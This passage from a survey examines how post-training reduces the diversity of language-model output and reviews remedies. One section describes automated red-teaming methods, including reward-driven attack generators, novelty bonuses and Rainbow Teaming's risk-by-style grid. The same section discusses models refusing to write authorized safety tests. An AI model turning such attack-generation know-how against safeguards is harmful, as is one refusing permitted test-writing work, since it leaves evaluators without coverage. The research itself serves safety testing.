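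Much of that gain probably came from a change of model. The other prompts ran on a GPT-4 version from March 2023, while the multi-step prompt ran on a newer one that could handle longer text. In a later study, GPT-4 Turbo reached a similarity of 0.244 with an ordinary prompt. When Meincke and colleagues ran both prompts on the newer model, the multi-step prompt still raised the estimated number of reachable ideas from 3,700 to 4,700. But its ideas were less similar to one another than the basic prompt's only up to about the 750th idea.

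In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) later used the same product task to compare more remedies. Each row of the table describes either a pool of 100 AI ideas or the students' pool, and a higher distance means more variety. GPT-4o wrote the ideas in every row except the first two.

| Source of the ideas | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
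| Four models from different companies | 0.763 |
| A random persona in each session | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| Multi-step prompt | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 |
| Ordinary prompt for a list | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas, made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea per session | 0.452 |

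The bottom row is further evidence that asking for a list of ideas works better than asking for one idea repeatedly, because the model repeats the same ideas in each new session. Asking for bolder ideas also made them less varied, because the model kept making the same kinds of change, such as adding a scent.

Personas worked better here than for mathematics problems, where they mostly changed the story around the same calculation. A persona changes the substance of a product idea because a nursing student on night shifts needs different products from a commuter. A sonnet in the prompt adds just as much randomness but has little to do with what students need.

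The four-model pool was not significantly less varied than the students' ideas. But GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied of the four, scored 0.756 alone, and adding the other three raised the score by only 0.007. Pooling mainly protects a user who doesn't know which model to choose, which can matter because individual models scored from 0.495 to 0.756. o3-mini, a reasoning model that repeatedly proposed desk organizers, had the lowest score.

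A user can also generate more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the GPT-4o pool grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

The missing ideas may not have been worth finding. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 proposed, the less likely potential customers were to say they would buy the product. GPT-4's ideas were also seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10% for purchase intent. Both results support the view that a model's narrower range mostly excludes weak ideas. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both purchase intent and novelty, so GPT-4's higher average purchase intent did not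 translate into more unusual products that people would buy.

These experiments compare post-trained models with people, so they can't show what post-training removed. The human pools also combined the work of many students, and a single student asked for 100 ideas might repeat themselves too.

### Ideas in research agents

AI research agents search the literature, propose ideas and sometimes run the experiments themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five agent designs, each running on five language models. Every run started from five related papers in one of 155 research areas. The average distance between the agents' ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The agents' ideas were more alike than the human papers in every scientific field except mathematics, or 11 of 12.

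The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. By the pooling formula, even an unlimited number of such models would close only about a third of the gap to human papers. Pooling nearly closed the gap in product design, but the best single model there was already close to the human score.

The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than did later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). This comparison favours the humans, because an agent starts from all five papers, whereas a human paper may cite one in passing and concern something else. Still, the agents stayed close even though their prompts asked for novel ideas and most agent designs could search for other papers.

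Letting an agent find its own papers doesn't seem to make its ideas more original. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), letting agents do this made ideas more feasible and specific and evened out differences in idea diversity between models, but left measured originality unchanged. However, the benchmark's model judge agrees with people less on originality than on any other score. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the idea-writing stages of automated research systems produced the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original. Conversations between several agents may make ideas more diverse. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), adding agents, rounds of discussion or more varied personas each increased diversity, although GPT-4 was the only judge of the ideas' quality.

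For agents that run their own experiments, researchers can check whether varied ideas lead to better results. The best evidence that they do comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, better-performing agents tended to have more diverse ideas. That correlation could arise simply because stronger models have both more ideas and better coding skills, so the team also varied the diversity of ideas in a controlled experiment and found that performance rose with diversity.

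*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence from finance. It tests agents that turn a research report into factors (formulas meant to predict returns). Across 28 runs, agents whose ideas within a round were less alike tended to end with higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score). The number of hypotheses per round also fell at different rates. By the sixth round, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposed six on average and GPT-6.1 Sol about 15. But the benchmark rewards variety directly, because it accepts a new factor only if it isn't too closely correlated with those already accepted. It also covered only four models, and the two GPT models may have scored higher for reasons other than variety.

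Two studies named FML-bench reached different conclusions about whether diversity helps agents do machine learning research. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored more widely tended to do better when they ran on the same language model. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on a common system across 18 tasks and found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final result. Fast early progress and a focused direction predicted success instead. The later study offers a plausible explanation: greedy search tends to do better when improvements are easy to find, and broader strategies tend to do better when improvements are rare.

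An agent also has to choose well among the ideas it generates. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that model judges prefer text resembling their own output, so an agent that ranks its own ideas may pass over the most unusual ones.

### Refusing to write tests and writing the same ones

In automated red-teaming, one model writes test inputs, the system under test responds, and a classifier or another model decides whether the response is a failure. The share of tests that cause failures is a poor measure of the model writing them. If 900 of its 1,000 tests cause failures, its success rate is 90%, but those failures might all come from the same flaw. Another model might cause only 100 failures but expose 40 different flaws.

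A post-trained model can fail to generate varied red-team tests in two ways. It may refuse because the tests resemble harmful requests, or it may comply but write the same few tests repeatedly. Suppose one model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests but writes a different test for each of the other 100, while another never refuses but writes only 20 different tests, 50 times each. The first model produces five times as many distinct tests. Using a version of it trained to refuse less could produce more, but reducing refusals would not fix the second model's repetition.

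The two obstacles can also interact. A model that refuses mainly in the most dangerous subject areas leaves gaps where testers most need coverage, even if the tests it does write are varied.

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) measured both tendencies in the same models, though not on the task of writing tests. The table shows each model's average number of distinct answers to open-ended requests from NoveltyBench, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

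| Model | Distinct answers, base | Distinct answers, instruct | Harmful requests fulfilled, base | Harmful requests fulfilled, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 41% | 4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 53% | 23% |

Post-training reduced both the number of distinct answers and the share of harmful requests fulfilled in every model, but not by matching amounts. The Llama and OLMo instruct models gave similar numbers of distinct answers, yet Llama fulfilled more than twice as many harmful requests as OLMo. Further training by Samuel and colleagues raised Qwen's distinct answers to 6.0 while it still fulfilled only 3% of harmful requests, so a model can regain variety and keep refusing harmful requests.

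These figures are only suggestive for red-teaming, because a model that refuses to help with a crime might still write test cases for an authorized safety evaluation. The base models' variety also includes many failed answers. In a test of checkable instructions, Qwen's base model met all the requirements in only 35% of the prompts, compared with 82% for the instruct version. A tester who needs inputs aimed at a particular weakness would have to discard many of the base model's attempts.

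### What a reward for success does

The best-known early evidence of narrowing in red-teaming comes from reinforcement learning to elicit offensive replies, rather than from assistant training. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They compared simple prompting with several other methods, including reinforcement learning that rewarded the question-writing model when the chatbot's reply was offensive. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty elicited offensive replies most often, but its questions were among the most repetitive.

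The generator started as an ordinary language model with no assistant training, so the experiment shows output narrowing when a model is rewarded for success. It doesn't show how a base model compares with a chatbot at writing tests. As in RLHF, when the KL penalty is weak, a small difference in score can determine which type of question dominates, and the reward doesn't encourage the generator to look for other types.

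Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that repetition no longer pays. Their generator also earns points when a test differs from earlier ones in wording and meaning. In simplified form,

reward = success + w × (1 − similarity to the closest earlier test)

where w sets the value of novelty. With w = 0.5, an exact copy of a test that scores 0.9 for success earns 0.9. A new test that scores only 0.7 for success but has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest predecessor earns 1.0, so the generator does better by moving on. Hong and colleagues report wider coverage than earlier methods with equal or better success.

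The weight must be chosen carefully. With w = 1, a string of nonsense unlike any earlier test earns 1.0, more than the copy, even though it exposes no failure. A generator that ran out of new working tests would then produce nonsense. The reward is also only as reliable as its similarity measure. If two tests exploit the same flaw in different words, the generator may earn a novelty bonus for both.

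*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) fixes the categories in advance instead. It stores tests in a grid, for example with types of risk along one side and attack styles along the other. A model edits an existing test to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces the cell's current test only if a judge finds it more effective. Ten risks and ten styles give 100 cells, and a strong test in one cell can't replace a weaker test in another. AlphaEvolve's program store protects unusual programs in the same way.

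*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the generation of red-team tests into two steps. A model first generates many different goals, each describing a kind of failure to look for. A second model then learns to write tests for a given goal, and is rewarded both for achieving the goal and for differing from its earlier attempts. Because the goal is part of the prompt, even a generator that writes only one test per goal can cover a thousand goals with a thousand tests, much as a narrow model can write varied training data from varied documents. People can also check a list of goals for repetition and gaps far more easily than the tests themselves.

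All three remedies can make a narrow generator more useful, but none of these studies was designed to compare a base model with its post-trained version as a test writer. Hong and colleagues' generator was GPT-2, which had no assistant training, so the narrowing their method corrects comes from the success reward. Archives and goal lists depend on a model that follows instructions closely, which favours post-trained models as long as they don't refuse. Their coverage is also limited to the categories or goals someone supplies. A base model's less predictable output might occasionally expose a kind of failure nobody had thought to list, but a tester would have to recognize it among many tests that expose nothing.

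## Changing post-training to keep variety

Filters, archives and varied prompts work around a model's lack of variety. But a developer who controls the training can try to prevent the loss by changing the examples in SFT, the pairs in preference tuning or the objective in reinforcement learning. Which of these to change depends on where the variety is lost. In Olmo 3, most of it disappeared during SFT, so a better reinforcement learning objective could only have protected the variety that remained.

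### Several answers to each training prompt

Most SFT datasets have only one answer per prompt. PRISM, the training method from Xu and colleagues that beat verbalized sampling on story quality, collects several. It gathers candidate answers from several teacher models. A program then lists the features of each answer, such as the phrases in a mathematical solution, and repeatedly picks the answer that adds the most new features. If the first pick has features a, b and c, the program would choose an answer with e and f, which adds two features, over one with a, b and d, which adds one.

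PRISM also adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens in the prompt. During training, the same prompt appears with different noise and different answers, so the model can learn to choose an answer based on the noise. Fresh noise then gives the user a different answer each time. The table shows story-writing results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with both scores out of 100.

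| Training | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Random answers, with noise | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Varied answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Varied answers, with noise (PRISM) | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Choosing varied answers produced most of the gain in variety. Adding noise to that training raised variety by only about one more point but raised quality by nine, which is surprising because the noise was meant to help choose between answers. A Llama model showed the same pattern. None of these rows varies the number of teachers, so the case for using more teachers still rests mainly on the arithmetic of SFT.

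On AIME 2024, a Llama model trained with PRISM solved 23% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 10% after ordinary SFT, a difference of four problems out of 30. On the larger MATH benchmark, the gain was 2.4 points.

### Labels that separate the idea from the writing

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a more radical change that begins in pretraining. A language model tags each passage of the pretraining text with its topic, setting, characters and similar details, and the new model learns to write the tags before the passage. The example answers in SFT have tags too, but the training ignores the model's predictions of them. SFT therefore teaches the model how to write an answer that fits given tags, not which tags to choose. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, perhaps "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match. In symbols,

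P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(tags | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, tags)

where the sum runs over all possible tags. SFT is meant to change only the second factor, so the first keeps the range that the model learned in pretraining.

The largest model tested had 2.5 billion parameters. Its stories had an average entropy of 8.30 across eight attributes such as genre and location, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.56 for the ordinary base model. The labels therefore prevented about 85% of the loss of entropy. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 62.3%, against 62.4% with ordinary SFT.

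A further experiment tested the idea more directly by training on about 200,000 short stories with either a narrow or a wide range of topics and narrative personas. Ordinary SFT models produced less varied output when the training stories were less varied. The labelled models were much less sensitive to the range of topics and hardly affected by the range of personas.

The labels help less if developers add them only after pretraining. In a 1-billion-parameter model, labelling only the SFT answers raised entropy from 6.64 to 7.06, while labelling the pretraining text as well raised it to 7.67. The method therefore suits companies about to train a new model, and they would have to pay for another model to label the pretraining text. The experiments also stopped after SFT, so preference tuning or reinforcement learning might still narrow the range of labels the model chooses.

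### Pairing a rare good answer with a common one

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, so a developer can change what the model learns by changing the pairs. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues proposed Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which samples many answers to a prompt and divides them into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual high-reward answer to the most common low-reward one.

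Suppose a model's answers include a good common joke, a good rare joke and a bad common joke. DivPO trains the model to prefer the good rare joke to the bad common one. Given this pair, ordinary preference tuning would also favour the rare joke, because it is better. The pair doesn't teach the model to prefer the rare joke to the good common one, which is the joke it overuses.

ReDiPO, from Samuel and colleagues, builds that missing pair:

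1. It samples 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.
2. The instruct model rewrites each base answer in its own style but keeps the idea, much as the corrector does in BARE.
3. Filters remove unsafe answers and those with low reward scores.
4. Each remaining answer gets a novelty score of 1 minus its similarity to the closest other answer.
5. ReDiPO pairs answers with similar rewards, marks the more novel one as preferred, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in novelty.
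6. Ordinary DPO trains the instruct model on those pairs.

The next table shows the number of distinct answers in ten samples on NoveltyBench. The last column gives the share of prompts where the model followed every checkable instruction, before and after ReDiPO.

| Model | Instruct | DivPO | ReDiPO | Base | Instructions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 81.7% → 81.2% |
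| OLMo-3-7B | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 82.3% → 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 74.3% → 68.4% |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap in variety to the base models, though some of the base models' variety consists of unusable answers. The models also fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than before. The main drawback was a 6-point drop in Llama's instruction-following score. Each training run took at most about five hours on a single GPU, not counting generating and scoring the answers.

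When Samuel and colleagues chose OLMo's pairs at random, the model gave only 5.8 distinct answers, so the choice of pairs produced most of the gain. Without the rewriting step, it gave 6.6. The DivPO figures come from their own version of DivPO, which used low token probability to measure novelty, so the original might do better.

Training for variety can also weaken safety training. DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO when both were used to train Qwen3-4B on creative-writing prompts (6.8 against 5.9). But the DDPO model fulfilled 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for ReDiPO and 4% for the original instruct model. It also scored 5.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.4 for ReDiPO.

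ReDiPO compares each answer with the others but does not reward the set as a whole. Methods that reward sets need fresh groups of samples throughout training. Li and colleagues at Cornell, who simulated how correct answers disappear, tried one such method, DQO, on mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy fell from 20.9% to 14.7%, and pass@8 fell from 44.2% to 29.8%.

### Forward and reverse KL

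In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is the obvious place to protect variety, and its direction determines what it punishes. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers, A and B, half of the time each. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's:

reverse KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y))

forward KL = Σ ref(y) log(ref(y)/π(y))

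| Trained model's share of B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it levels off at 0.69 when the model stops writing B. With a penalty weight of 0.001, losing B lowers the reward by less than 0.001. Forward KL keeps rising because the reference model still writes B half of the time. As GX-Chen and colleagues argued, forward KL won't make a rare correct answer more common relative to others. It can only penalize the model heavily for losing that answer.

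*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a training method based on this idea. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into one set, along with a correct answer to each, and the rest go into a second set. On the first set, the model trains only to stay close to its original answers. On the second set, it trains on reward alone, with no KL penalty.

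With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer y is log ref(y) − log π(y). Training can change only the second term, so this part of the method amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. It needs no copy of the reference model during training, which keeps the compute required close to GRPO's.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using Bird as the training task. Spider is a second set of database questions. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

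| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On the training task, forward KL preserved no more coverage than reverse KL, and both stayed below the original model. Forward KL did better on other tasks, where DPH-RL mostly stopped the model from forgetting what it could already do. DPH-RL also treats solved and unsolved problems differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction. With the reward and the penalty applied to every problem, Bird pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the original model, but single-answer accuracy dropped to 57.4.

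DPH-RL did less well in the Cornell team's tests on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging 24.0% with one attempt and 45.1% with eight, slightly below GRPO's 24.8% and 45.4%. The team's own method, TAR, stores varied correct solutions from the starting model and retrains the model on a solution only if that solution has become less likely than it was at the start. The strength of the correction is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the average fall in log-probability per token, so a fall of 0.1 gives a strength of about 0.1 and a fall of 1 gives 0.63.

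TAR reached 24.9% with one attempt and 46.9% with eight. The eight-attempt score is 1.5 points higher than GRPO's, mostly because TAR solved three more problems on AMC, a small competition benchmark. Building the store took 128 attempts at each of 7,500 training problems, or 960,000 answers.

### Training towards the filtered base model

A penalty also ties the model to the reference model's mistakes. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead set the target as the base model with its wrong answers removed. If the base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answers 60%, the target gives A 75% and B 25%.

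The optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning approaches this target as the penalty weight b shrinks, but training with reverse KL can't use the target directly, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) proves. The target gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so reverse KL is infinite for any model that might give one, which includes every standard language model. In the example, a model that gives A 74%, B 25% and wrong answers 1% of the time nearly matches the target, yet its reverse KL is infinite. A model that always gives A has a reverse KL of only 0.29. Forward KL ranks the two models the other way, with 0.01 for the first and infinity for the second.

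This proof doesn't establish that small penalties cause collapse. The paper argues for that informally and illustrates the argument with a toy model that writes three symbols and succeeds if the first and last match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't learn the rule properly. With b = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three sequences that each repeat one symbol. With b = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence.

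The best fit by forward KL had close to the target's variety, but only 39% of its sequences were valid, barely above the base model's 35%. When a model can't represent the target, forward KL sacrifices accuracy and reverse KL sacrifices variety. A large language model is far less limited in what it can represent than this toy model, so the trade-off should be milder.

Kruszewski and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a point between the two directions. Their method, α-DPG, gives each answer a reward of

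(target probability / current probability)^(1−α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. An α near 0 corresponds to forward KL and an α near 1 to reverse KL. Suppose a correct proof is 16 times as likely under the target as under the current model. With α = 0.25, it earns 16^0.75 − 1 = 7, while a correct proof that already has its target probability earns 0 and a wrong one earns −1. With α = 0.999, the two correct proofs earn almost the same, as in ordinary RLVR, and the rare one gets no special help.

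The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. After GRPO training without a penalty, the model did much better than the starting model with one attempt per problem, but worse with 16. With α = 0.25, α-DPG solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method tested, and it still improved on the starting model with one attempt. With α close to 1, it matched the single-attempt accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

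A much simpler change, using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, also worked fairly well. It kept most hard problems solvable, although it made fewer problems easy. Yue and colleagues had found that a penalty of 0.001 didn't protect coverage, but that penalty is a hundred times weaker. Developers should probably try a stronger KL penalty before they adopt a new objective.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

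If a user will draw k answers and keep the best, a developer can train for that directly. An attempt then earns credit according to how much it improves the best score in a group. MaxPO, from Takashiro and colleagues, calculates the credit for each attempt as

(average best score of groups of k that include it) − (average best score of groups of k that don't)

Suppose best-of-k training uses eight attempts at a problem and k is 2. If only one attempt is correct, it receives a credit of 1. If four are correct, each correct attempt receives 0.29. If seven are correct, each receives 0, because any two of the other attempts already include a success. Ordinary training that subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts would give credits of 1, 0.57 and 0.14, so it keeps reinforcing solutions to problems the model has nearly mastered. Best-of-k training reduces this waste, as does gating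 solved problems, described earlier.

Compared with an earlier best-of-k method, MaxPO improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It outperformed GRPO at moderate and large numbers of attempts, but GRPO was competitive with very few attempts. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiment, a different best-of-k method increased coverage but barely changed single-attempt accuracy.

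The objective doesn't reward variety among correct answers. Two copies of one proof receive the same reward as two unrelated proofs, so the objective is better suited to someone who needs a single success than to someone building a dataset.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes balancing correct answers by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of the samples. Suppose six of eight samples say A and two say B, and both answers are correct, with a reward of 1. Each A then earns 1.33 and each B earns 4, so the two answers earn the same total. In theory, the model learns to give answers in proportion to their rewards.

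That is a drawback when answers differ in quality, because an answer half as good as the best one would appear half as often. The method also requires a way to tell which samples count as the same answer, which is easy in the paper's grid-world test but much harder for essays. In the grid-world test, the method found all four rewarded regions, while GRPO settled on one.

### Comparing the remedies

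These figures come from different models and tests, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. "Repeated sampling" means that a program checked the answers, which resembles best-of-n sampling with a reliable verifier.

| Method | Largest model here | Change in variety or coverage | Change for a single answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in pretraining and SFT | 2.5B | Story entropy 6.88 → 8.30, against SFT | Accuracy 62.4% → 62.3% | Diversity scores |
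| PRISM | 8B | Story variety 30.9 → 41.4, against SFT (Qwen) | Story quality 43.7 → 51.0 | Repeated sampling, further RL |
| DivPO (Samuel and colleagues' version) | 8B | Distinct answers 0%, −6%, −4% | Llama's instruction-following 74% → 60% | Diversity scores |
| ReDiPO | 8B | Distinct answers +134%, +33%, +44% | Llama's instruction-following 74% → 68% | Diversity scores |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 8B | Spider pass@16 80.6% → 85.7%, against GRPO | 73.0% → 77.4% | Repeated sampling |
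| TAR | 0.5B | Pass@8 45.4% → 46.9%, against GRPO | 24.8% → 24.9% | Repeated sampling |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 7B | Highest pass@256 of the methods tested | Lower than GRPO | Repeated sampling |
| MaxPO | 7B | Pass@256 up 5.2% (Qwen), against an earlier method | GRPO competitive at small k | Repeated sampling |

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a downstream use beyond repeated sampling. They used PRISM models as starting points for reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, and report that these models' attempts stayed more varied than those of ordinary SFT models. None of these experiments used a repaired model to write training data for a student or to run a tree search. Varied prompts already help so much with synthetic data that a gain on NoveltyBench might make little difference to a large pipeline.

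The reinforcement learning methods also preserve less variety than their papers' wording suggests. DPH-RL's "base model" for database queries was an instruct model, and α-DPG's had already gone through SFT. Both methods try to preserve the variety a model has when reinforcement learning begins, by which point much of the original variety may already be lost.

### A separate model for generation

A company could give users a reliable assistant and keep a separate, more varied model for writing training data or searching for solutions. That model could be the base model, an early RLVR checkpoint or a version trained for variety. Samuel and colleagues trained ReDiPO with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to an existing model, so a developer could in principle switch those weights on only when they want varied output. The second model would still need its own safety checks, especially if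 it is a base model.

People outside the company that trained a model have fewer choices. Many developers release only the final model, which rules out ReDiPO and other methods that use the matching base model. PRISM doesn't need a base model, because it can fine-tune an instruct model on answers from other models. Some open models still have base versions available, including the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 models that Samuel and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, all with no more than 8 billion parameters.

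Base models may also be less free of chatbot influence than they used to be if their training text includes the chatbot answers and rewritten web pages described earlier. The results for the three base models fit this. Llama 3.1, the oldest, met all the checkable instructions on 9% of prompts, compared with 23% for OLMo 3 and 35% for Qwen3, which is half Llama's size. More instruction-style text in pretraining would explain the difference, but so would better training in general.

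Qwen3's base model nevertheless gave as many distinct answers as Llama's, at 8.8 out of ten. Greater familiarity with instructions therefore doesn't seem to have reduced its variety much on this test. But the scores are so close to the maximum of ten that the test could easily miss a loss of variety that would show up over thousands of samples.
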